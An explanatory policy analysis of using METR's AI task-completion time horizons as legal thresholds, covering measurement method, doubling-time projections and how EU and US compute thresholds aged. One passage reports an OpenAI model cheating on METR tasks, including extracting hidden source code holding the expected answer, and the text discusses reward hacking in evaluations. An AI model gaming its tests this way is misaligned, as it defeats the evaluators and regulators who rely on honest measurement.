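# Fixed, indexed and agency-updated legal thresholds for AI task-completion time horizons

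## What a time horizon measures and what a legal threshold does

The time horizon of an AI model is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. At that rate, a model with a time horizon of four hours has a roughly even chance of completing a task that would take a competent professional four hours. The best-known time-horizon figures come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research institute in Berkeley, California. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, it is a nonprofit of about 30 people that split off from another AI safety group in 2023. Private philanthropies pay for most of its work, and the big AI companies give it free computing credits but no money.

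METR introduced the time horizon measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Fox notes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that the resulting chart is now a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a broad synthesis of research on AI capabilities and risks. A legislature could write a time horizon into law as the threshold that determines which systems a developer must report or test, which need a licence, and which nobody may build. But the best time horizon among the public models that METR tests has doubled every four to seven months, so a threshold that suits its purpose when the law passes may be a poor fit two years later.

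### How METR arrives at the number

METR starts with a suite of more than a hundred tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program can score the result. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page with METR's current figures, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions as the AI. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one engineer needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long (the square root of one times four), whereas an ordinary average would give two and a half. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

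Then METR gives the model tools, runs it six times on each task, and has reviewers look through suspicious runs for reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the work. Every task now has a human time and a share of successful runs. Through these points METR fits a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that statisticians use for probabilities, with the logarithm of human time on the horizontal axis:

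P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(ln h − ln t))), which is the same as 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here P(t) is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and h and k come from the fit. At t = h the chance is one half for any k, so h is the 50% time horizon. The value of k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose a hypothetical model succeeds in 80% of its runs on one-hour tasks, 50% on four-hour tasks and 20% on sixteen-hour tasks. A curve with h = 4 hours and k = 1 fits all three points, giving 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8 at one hour and 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 at sixteen hours. The model's 50% time horizon is four hours and its 80% time horizon is one hour. If a bill set a threshold of "a two-hour time horizon" without specifying the success rate, it would be unclear whether this model exceeded it.

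The gap between the two figures also varies from model to model. The 80% horizon equals h divided by 4^(1/k). A model with the same four-hour horizon but a flatter curve (k = 0.5) would therefore have an 80% horizon of fifteen minutes.

A law that uses a time horizon as a threshold has to name a success rate. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar and that a chart based on it doesn't show reliability, which he considers the central weakness of current AI. He has a point, and one of the original paper's main authors concedes part of it in a note for METR, saying that some work is worth handing to an AI only at success rates of 98% or more. The invented model's 98% horizon is about five minutes. But nobody can measure horizons well at such high success rates. The same author estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly diverse tasks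 in every band of task length. The tasks would also have to be nearly free of errors, because if 2% of them were broken, every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

Even the 80% horizon can fall when a model gets better at very hard tasks. The curve has only two parameters, so it cannot bend separately at its top and bottom, and better results on those tasks can flatten all of it. An improved model could therefore fall below a legal threshold based on the 80% horizon.

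### What the number does not mean

A time horizon measures task difficulty, though people often take it for the time an AI can work alone. On tasks they complete, AI agents are typically several times faster than people. Many small tasks also don't add up to a longer time horizon. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

A time horizon also does not mean that a model can do every task of that length, even within the suite. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest. Horizons can also be very different outside software. For computer use that depends on vision, they are 40 to 100 times shorter, according to the author's note for METR.

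The people whose completion times set the time horizon are closer to a freelancer on the first day than to someone who knows the project. Top engineers would have finished the tasks sooner, which would have given the same model a shorter horizon. A statute that used the published figure would therefore also depend on the choice of people timed.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further and doubts that we can learn much of substance from the chart. He considers the human sample small and biased, and he quotes the original paper's list of ways in which its tasks differ from real ones: a program scores them, no other agents take part, resources are rarely limited, and mistakes seldom have consequences.

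Some newer evidence supports his view. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of its two-to-four-hour research assignments and 35% of its four-to-eight-hour ones without human intervention, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Both rates are below 50%, even though Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had scored about sixteen hours on METR's suite months earlier. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such company data to argue that the benchmark greatly overstates what AI can do in practice and that the gap is widening. The comparison is loose because the models, tasks and standards of success differ, and OpenAI assessed its own agents. Still, METR itself has found that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

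METR has since moved towards such work. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, as Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

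The width of the confidence intervals may matter more to a lawmaker than any of the points above. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the estimate for the model's successor, Claude Opus 4.6, as 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. If a law set its threshold at eight hours, the estimate for the older model would be below it and the estimate for the newer one above it, but both intervals would include eight hours.

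These intervals are wide partly because the models had begun to solve the hardest tasks in the suite, and adding longer tasks should narrow them. Historically the error was about a factor of two in each direction, which is still large for a rule that carries penalties. A legal threshold makes small differences between models matter. An author writing for METR, however, says that the aim was always to find the slope of the long-run trend, and that it makes little sense to care whether a model is just below the frontier or 10% above the previous best.

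### What a threshold does

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert study for the state's government, defines a threshold as a simple rule that compares some quantity with a set value and applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. Such rules are common in law. In the United States, for example, a business with less than $500,000 in annual revenue falls outside the "enterprise coverage" that brings record-keeping duties. Thresholds are meant to keep the burden in proportion to the risk and to the means of whoever bears it.

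Lawmakers choose the consequences of crossing the threshold separately. The developer may only have to notify an authority, or may have to test the model and report serious incidents. A stricter law could require a licence before training or release, and the strictest would ban the system.

One form of ban caps the time horizon of AI systems to keep them as tools under human direction, on the reasoning that a system that can manage only short tasks has to come back to a person for the next one. But the cap would limit the difficulty of each task, not how long a system runs or how many tasks it does in a row. A program could feed a capped model one short task after another with nobody watching, so keeping a person in charge would also require a rule about supervision.

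Every threshold misclassifies some cases. It is over-inclusive when it covers systems that the law's purpose gives no reason to burden, and under-inclusive when it misses systems that the purpose covers. Suppose a law aims to prevent cyberattacks carried out by AI and sets its threshold at a time horizon of eight hours. A model that scores ten hours because it is good at routine programming must comply, even though it is poor at breaking into networks. A model that specializes in break-ins but scores six hours on the whole suite is exempt. Raising the threshold to twelve hours would exempt the first model but also more models that can break into networks, while lowering it to five would cover the second model along with many ordinary ones.

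Compute thresholds have the same weakness. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI after training, cites four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identified for building a model that has frontier capabilities but stays below a training-compute threshold. One is to fine-tune an existing smaller model.

Whether a case counts as an error depends on the threshold's purpose. A risk-based threshold is set where lawmakers judge a capability to become dangerous, regardless of how capable the most advanced models are. A draft bill by Anthropic is close to purely risk-based, though it specifies harms instead of a capability. According to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, the US government could halt a model only over an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to at least 50 people, and only if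 the risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developers' control.

A time horizon doesn't measure deaths or financial losses, so someone would have to establish how hours relate to harm, and no one has done so. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, no major regulatory framework has yet defined "acceptable risk" in measurable terms.

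A frontier-based threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models of the day, whatever their absolute level of capability. The rationale is usually that new dangers will appear in these models before anyone knows what to look for. Whoever sets the threshold doesn't have to decide how many hours are too many, but does have to decide whether the frontier includes models that a company uses internally and has not released.

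As time horizons grow, a fixed threshold may come to cover nearly every model. If the threshold is meant to limit risk, that may be the right result, because if an eight-hour horizon is dangerous today, it will probably still be dangerous when cheap models reach it, unless defences have improved. If the threshold is meant to single out frontier models, it has failed. A threshold that rises with the frontier continues to cover the newest systems but releases older ones that are as capable as before, so it suits the second purpose but may fail the first.

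Legislators can choose among three basic designs. A fixed threshold is a number in a statute that only the legislature can change. An indexed threshold is a fraction or multiple of the longest time horizon on record, such as half, and changes when that record does. An agency-updated threshold is a number that an executive body may change within limits set by the legislature.

### Time horizons in existing law

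A limited search of research papers and news reports in 2026 found no enacted law or pending bill that uses a time horizon. The search did not cover the full texts of statutes and bills, so an obscure example may exist.

Lawmakers have used thresholds based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. These are input thresholds, whereas a threshold based on time horizon would be a capability threshold, set by what the model can do when tested. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* found that as of January 2025 AI-specific thresholds were based mainly on training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", and its developer must then assess and mitigate systemic risks and report serious incidents.

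The most drastic AI bill now before the US Congress also uses a compute threshold. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, and it remains in committee in both chambers. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version generally defines an advanced AI system as one trained with at least 10^25 operations, and requires the head of a new federal department to adjust that figure every year. Development of such systems would pause until the department had staff and safety rules in place. After that, companies would need authorisation to develop them and approval to deploy them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

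The bill's permanent ban is based on capability. It would outlaw any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or, in the summary by Cappelletti (*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026), has sufficient capabilities to plan and execute the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The reported definition describes the feared capability but includes no test or number for detecting it. An inspector could check the bill's other threshold with arithmetic, but it is only an indirect indication of what a system can do. A time horizon would fall somewhere between these two kinds of threshold.

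There is no time-horizon law to examine, so the evidence has to come from compute thresholds. They are a fair substitute in the respect that matters most here, because legislators set a numerical threshold for a quantity that was growing exponentially. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a study of how regulators could verify compute rules, puts the doubling time of frontier training compute at about six months and points out that the European threshold rests on at least three assumptions: that regulators can reliably measure training compute or get developers to report it, that 10^25 separates riskier systems from safer ones, and that it will remain a useful boundary as the field advances.

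## How fast the horizon grows and when a given number would be crossed

How long a time-horizon threshold keeps its purpose depends mainly on the frontier when the law passes and on the doubling time, d, which is the number of months the best measured time horizon takes to double. Neither is known precisely enough to predict a crossing to the month, but both are known well enough to tell whether a threshold is likely to last for months or for years.

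### Estimates of the doubling time

In its original paper of March 2025, METR found that the frontier time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The frontier here means the best result METR has published for any model it has tested, so it excludes models that companies keep for their own use. In January 2026, METR released a revised suite, with 228 tasks instead of 170, and recalculated the trend for three periods.

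| Models released | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, revised suite | In months | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 6.5 | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 4.3 | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 2.9 | 17-fold |

METR's confidence intervals are in brackets, and the last two columns convert the revised figures. The familiar "seven months" is six and a half months rounded up. Small differences in the doubling time d soon produce large differences in the time horizon. Over three years, growth at the rate in the first row multiplies the horizon by almost 50, while the rate in the last row multiplies it by more than 5,000.

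The three rows differ in reliability. The first combines newer scores with old ones for the oldest models, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, which METR did not retest. The last row has no interval, and only 11 of the models tested on the revised suite set a record when they came out. Lee also doubts that the recent acceleration is real. Claude Opus 4.6 scored twice as high as GPT-5.2, which had led two months earlier, but the interval around its score is so wide that the jump may be a statistical artifact.

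Several rougher estimates of the doubling time are close to four months. Newsroom America gives four months in its account of METR's chart, and unconfirmed accounts of METR's November 2026 update put the latest doubling time at about 3.6 months.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, gives a similar answer. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, cites a rule of thumb that about five points on this index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that the index has risen 14 points a year since late 2024 by Epoch's estimate, and 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version. At five points per doubling, these rates imply doubling times of 4.3 and 3.7 months. This check is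 only partly independent, because the rule of thumb comes from models that METR had measured.

Four months is therefore a reasonable central value for recent growth, with seven months as the slow case and 2.9 as the fast one.

### From a doubling time to a date

If the frontier today is H0 and doubles every d months, after t months it will be H0 × 2^(t/d). Setting this equal to a threshold H and solving for t gives the time until the frontier reaches the threshold:

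t = d × log2(H/H0)

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the present frontier and the threshold, and d is the length of each doubling in months. A threshold at four times the frontier is two doublings away, so the frontier would reach it in eight months if d = 4 and in fourteen if d = 7.

The best available starting point is a time horizon of 16 hours in April 2026, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, though the model's true horizon may well have been longer. When METR added an early version of the model to its chart on 8 May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

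Measurements of later models have not produced a firmer figure. In June METR (2026) began to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that its time horizon was much longer if attempts to cheat counted as successes rather than failures. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same basic setup. On one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. A law based on the time horizon would have to specify how to count such runs.

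The baseline is a time horizon of 16 hours in mid-April 2026. In the table, a work week is 40 hours, a work year is 2,000 hours, and a work month is a twelfth of a work year, or 167 hours.

| Threshold | Doublings needed | d = 2.9 months | d = 4 months | d = 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 1.3 | 3.8 months (August 2026) | 5.3 months (September 2026) | 9.3 months (January 2027) |
| 167 hours | 3.4 | 9.8 months (February 2027) | 13.5 months (end of May 2027) | 23.7 months (April 2028) |
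| 2,000 hours | 7.0 | 20.2 months (December 2027) | 27.9 months (August 2028) | 48.8 months (May 2030) |

Frontier models have already passed some thresholds that might have looked ambitious. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached a one-hour horizon in early 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours, a working day, in February 2026, at least on METR's central estimate.

Whether any model has passed 40 hours is harder to say. For late November 2026, seven months after the baseline, the formula gives a frontier of 32 hours at d = 7 and 54 hours at d = 4. Naam reports that Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, estimates 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful available models. Todd based his estimate on Anthropic's internal capability index, not on timed tests with tasks of that length. His range fits the slower rate (d = 7) better, although the comparison combines a benchmark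 score with an estimate made by a different method.

Raising the threshold delays the crossing by relatively little. Doubling it from 40 to 80 hours adds one doubling time, which is four months at d = 4. Multiplying it by ten adds about 13 months at d = 4 and 23 months at d = 7.

The formula can also give the threshold needed to stay ahead of the frontier for a given period. For five years from April 2026, the threshold would have to be about 6,100 hours (three years of work) at d = 7, or about 524,000 hours (262 years of work) at d = 4. Nobody could build a test for a 524,000-hour threshold, and it is doubtful whether a task of that size would still count as one task.

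Growth will also be less smooth than the dates in the table suggest. The frontier stays where it is until a company releases a better model, then jumps, sometimes by a whole doubling. METR takes at least one to two weeks to measure a model, and it doesn't measure every release. It warns against treating its chart as a complete record of the most capable models. A model could therefore exceed a legal threshold for some time before anyone published a score showing it.

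### How far the dates could move

An error in the estimated doubling time accumulates with each doubling, so it matters most for distant thresholds. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days. At those rates, the horizon would cross 40 hours between 4.6 and 7.0 months after the baseline, and 2,000 hours between about 24 and 37 months after it.

Changing the tasks can have nearly as large an effect. With the original suite, the horizon's doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The revised suite lowered some older models' scores and raised some newer ones, which shortened the doubling time to 131 days. That alone makes the 2,000-hour crossing almost eight months earlier, even though no model's abilities changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend.

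An error in the measured level, by contrast, shifts every crossing date by the same amount, however far away the threshold is. If the true baseline is g times the measured one, the shift is d × log2(g), where d is the doubling time. A reanalysis in November 2026 found that the doubling times were robust but that the levels could be systematically off by a factor of 2.3. That error would move every date by 4.8 months if the doubling time is 4 months and by 8.4 months if it is 7. If the true frontier in April 2026 was 2.3 times the measured 16 hours, it was already at 37 hours, and a 40-hour threshold would have been obsolete within weeks.

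METR's estimates for single models could be off by about as much. On the revised suite, METR estimates 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with an upper limit of 729 minutes, 2.3 times the estimate.

The effect on a law depends on how the law defines its threshold. If a statute refers to METR's published scores, and those scores are all too low by the same factor, the published frontier will still reach the threshold on the date the published trend implies, but the models will be more capable by then than their scores indicate. If that factor were 2.3, lawmakers who chose 40 hours because of what a 40-hour model might do would get models with a true time horizon of 92 hours when the rule took effect. This could defeat the purpose of a risk-based threshold, but it hardly matters for a frontier-based one, since all models shift together.

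So far, forecasts from the long-run trend have mostly underestimated growth. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a member of METR's staff, describes one such case. At the start of 2026 the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, and the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Claude Mythos Preview reached 16 hours by spring. With d = 7, the formula predicts that the increase from five hours to 16 would take almost a year, but it took about five months.

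Something similar happened with a related measure, the time horizon of models that must answer without writing out their reasoning. *Think Fast*, which used data up to April 2026, gave a median forecast that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimated that the horizon of OpenAI's new model was probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because few of the tasks were too hard for Astra, but even the bottom of its full range, 8 minutes, is above the 7 minutes forecast for 2028.

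### Whether growth will stay exponential

Everything so far assumes that d stays constant. METR tested this assumption in its original paper by fitting other curves to models released between early 2019 and March 2025. A straight line and a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a finite date, both fitted much worse than an exponential. METR also rejects a logistic curve, which would level off, because it has seen no slowdown. A logistic curve looks exponential at first, and any estimate of its ceiling would depend on tiny differences in the early data. The exponential describes the past well, but the data come from a period when AI systems contributed little to building their successors.

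A perfectly straight trend would not mean that each doubling represents the same amount of progress. Fithian's paper finds that equal multiples of a time horizon are not equally hard to achieve. Going from one hour to two and from 16 hours to 32 are each one doubling on METR's chart, but the second may require more or less improvement than the first. The regular spacing of past doublings is therefore weak evidence about the next one.

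The longest tasks are also the ones METR has measured least directly. People had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks in the revised suite that take eight hours or longer, and the times for the other 26 are estimates. If those estimates are too high, models that solve the tasks get time horizons that are too long, and progress at the frontier appears to speed up as models reach them.

The case for faster growth rests on a feedback loop. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that when AI does a large share of the coding and experiments, the next model arrives sooner and does even more of the work on its successor. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR's study of Anthropic found development there running very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of AI, but Anthropic redacted the most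 important evidence.

*METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that growth in time horizons will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Growth had reached about tenfold a year by early 2026, compared with 3.3-fold on the old trend. The prediction is based on how companies scale reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries tasks and receives a reward for success. A company can expand this training much faster than its computing budget while the training takes up a small share of that budget. This source of extra growth runs out once the share is sizable.

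METR's November 2026 update showed little sign of a slowdown. According to Newsroom America, METR found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. A slowdown in 2027 remains possible.

This dispute about feedback loops matters little for a legal threshold close to the frontier, but the crossing date for a threshold of a work year or more depends largely on who is right. Suppose the first doubling after April 2026 takes four months. The frontier then reaches 2,000 hours after 28 months if the doubling time stays constant, about 21 months if each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and about 38 months if each takes 10% more. It reaches 40 hours after 5.2 to 5.4 months in all three cases.

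### Evidence from real work

The dates when benchmark scores cross a given threshold may not hold for actual jobs. The most detailed evidence on this comes from inside OpenAI. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that between March and October 2026, the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

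Success rates varied widely between kinds of work, which the averages don't show. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. In broader categories, TechRadar reports 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. A time horizon for "research" would therefore change with the mix of tasks, even if the model stayed the same. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI warns of this problem, because employees may have given agents different work as the models improved. If they handed over harder tasks, the success rates understate the progress.

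Naam compares such data with what the benchmarks would predict. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable assignments and for faults in the agents' tools. Estimates based on the Epoch index and METR's scores are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

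Part of the gap arises because METR times newcomers, and a specialist in the field may be up to ten times faster. An hour on METR's scale can therefore be a few minutes' work for the researcher who would otherwise do the job. A tenfold difference would still leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

For a threshold that refers to real work, a 33-fold gap amounts to about five doublings, which would delay the crossing by 20 months if the horizon doubles every 4 months (d = 4) and by 35 months if it doubles every 7 (d = 7). By this estimate, AI would manage a 40-hour project at an actual company around two to four years after April 2026, well after its benchmark score had passed 40 hours.

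One reply is that if real-work horizons are always one thirty-third of benchmark horizons, they double just as often and reach the same numbers later. Naam accepts the arithmetic and notes that even a hundredfold gap is only seven doublings, but he denies that the gap is constant. He finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts.

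OpenAI's figures suggest that both sides may be right, at different success rates. Fitting METR's logistic curve to the two bands of tasks, with each band placed at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours), gives a 50% time horizon of about 51 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October. That is one doubling every five months, well within the range of METR's benchmark trends. But the 80% time horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, which would be one doubling every 19 months. The curve became flatter because agents improved proportionally more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones.

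The 80% figures are especially rough, because the curve is fitted to only two bands and 16 minutes lies far below both. Still, the crossing date may depend heavily on the success rate that a law specifies. If both growth rates continued, OpenAI's agents would reach a 40-hour horizon on the company's own research in about 21 months (mid-2028) at 50% success, but would take more than eleven years at 80% success.

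## How the 10^25 and 10^26 compute thresholds have aged

Most compute thresholds for AI models are set at either 10^25 or 10^26 operations of training compute. The European Union chose 10^25 and the United States chose 10^26, both in late 2023. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. Reaching 10^25 in three months would take about 4,000 of these chips, and reaching 10^26 would take about 40,000. Real training runs need more, because chips never run at full speed throughout.

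### What each number was meant to capture

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. According to Heim and Koessler, companies had to notify the federal government if they were developing, or planned to develop, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. A lower threshold of 10^23 operations applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

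No known model was close to 10^26 at the time. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, the largest model then available. The order's threshold was almost five times as high, so it applied only to the next generation of models.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports that the first model above 10^26 in Epoch's data was xAI's Grok-3, released that February. So no publicly released model is known to have exceeded the federal threshold during the fifteen months it was in force. Companies may still have filed some reports, because the duty to report began when a company planned a model, before its release.

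The European threshold served a different purpose, as a proxy for frontier capability. Negotiators agreed on it in December 2023, when a few models had already passed it, and the AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act presumes that models above the threshold have "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The set of models that meet this definition changes with every major release, but the compute threshold is fixed.

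According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, which gives the Act's text as of July 2026, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold or learning that its model will meet it. In the same notification, the provider can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that the model poses no systemic risk.

The Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles) suggest counting all the compute a developer uses to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run. They argue that fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the total, and 14% in the largest ordinary case they know of. They also argue that counting it would require endless recalculation, because downstream developers repeatedly fine-tune the same model. Their figures are from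 2024, before companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning, so excluding training after the main run could now lower a model's total by much more.

State legislation in the United States has reused the federal threshold of 10^26 operations. California's SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security when smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also uses 10^26 but counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. It reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also use 10^26.

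The states copied the executive order's 10^26 threshold, which no released model had exceeded when the order was issued in October 2023. By the time Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, customers were already using models above it, so the same number now covered existing products as well as future ones.

### How many models exceed each threshold

Epoch publishes its own list of models above the 10^25 threshold. To compile it, Epoch reviewed recent releases from companies with enough hardware to train at this scale, then searched the top of the main leaderboards and the most downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The list ends in mid-2025 with 33 models. The earlier counts below come from sorting those 33 by announcement date.

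| Date | Event | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 | Largest known training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | US executive order signed | 1 | 0 | 2.1 × 10^25 (GPT-4) |
| December 2023 | Political agreement on the AI Act | 4 | 0 | 5.0 × 10^25 (Gemini 1.0 Ultra) |
| August 2024 | AI Act enters into force | about 15 | 0 | 5.0 × 10^25 (Gemini 1.0 Ultra) |
| Mid-2025 | AI Act duties for these models about to begin | 33 | 2 | 4.6 × 10^26 (Grok-3) |
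| September 2026 | First full month of EU enforcement | no full count | no full count | about 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) |

During 2024, developers announced about two models a month above 10^25, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. A threshold that covered four models when negotiators agreed on it therefore covered more than thirty when the duties began to apply in August 2025. The Commission could not impose fines until August 2026.

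Both thresholds have fallen by a factor of about ten relative to the largest known training run. The European threshold, 10^25, was a fifth of the largest run in December 2023 and is now about a fiftieth. The American threshold, 10^26, was twice the largest run and is now about a fifth of it. So 10^26 is about as far below the largest run as 10^25 was when the Europeans chose it, a change that took roughly a year and a half. If time horizons double every four months, a fixed time-horizon threshold would fall behind by the same factor in about 13 months.

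Training at the scale of 10^25 operations has also become a smaller undertaking for the leading companies. Epoch AI estimates that it costs tens of millions of dollars, and that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold in two years, to the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. With one million H100s, a company could do dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once.

The 33 models come from twelve developers, so a regulator has fewer companies to deal with than the number of models suggests. Some of these developers, such as the Saudi oil company Aramco, may never offer their models in Europe. Epoch counts each training run once, even if the developer builds several variants from it. A law that treated every substantially modified version as a new model would cover more models than Epoch counts.

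No comparable count exists for 2026. In September, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, released in July 2025, as having the largest known training run, although it estimated that frontier training compute had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend had continued, the largest run by July 2026 would have used around 2.5 × 10^27 operations. Either training runs stopped growing at that pace or companies stopped publishing enough for anyone to estimate them, and the public evidence doesn't show which. The nearest substitute is Epoch's May 2025 median projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027.

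### How far to trust the counts

Training a model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (word fragment) in the training text. When a developer publishes the number of parameters and tokens, multiplying the two together and then by six gives an estimate of the training compute. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, the figure on Epoch's list.

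Few of the leading companies publish their models' training compute. Epoch rates 9 of its 33 entries as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and 10 as speculative. It gives no figure for 8 of the speculative entries, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It includes these 8 because their developers had the hardware and the models performed well. Epoch names another 22 models that it believes are below 10^25 but can't confidently rule out.

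When a model's training compute is unknown, Epoch often estimates it from benchmark scores, using a curve fitted to models with known compute. Epoch tested this method on models whose real compute it knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B was trained with 7.9 × 10^24 operations, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which would wrongly put the model above the European threshold of 10^25. The estimate for DeepSeek-v2 was 4.6 times the true figure.

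Errors of that size matter because many models are close to the threshold. Of the 25 entries with a numerical estimate, 12 are at or below 2.2 × 10^25, although Epoch used the benchmark method for only some of them. Inflection-2.5 is on the list because Epoch assumed it used at least 10^25, given that it outperformed its predecessor, which had used that much. Its developer said it used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would put it at 8.4 × 10^24.

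The count of models above 10^26, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, is no more certain, because Epoch's estimate for Claude Opus 4 ranges from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. It is safest to say only that at least one model had passed the American threshold by mid-2025.

Using benchmark scores to judge a compute threshold is somewhat circular. A developer that trains more efficiently gets higher scores from the same compute, so the method overestimates how much compute it used. Epoch declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro's compute this way for that reason. Developers know how much compute they used, so a regulator that can demand their records is in a much better position than the public.

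### Capable models below the thresholds

The clearest examples of capable models below the European threshold of 10^25 operations come from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which has no model on Epoch's list. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The same rule of six gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. DeepSeek then trained V3 further to make R1, which reasons step by step before it answers. In the company's own tests, R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1. Epoch believes o1 is above 10^25, so two models of similar ability are probably on opposite sides of the threshold.

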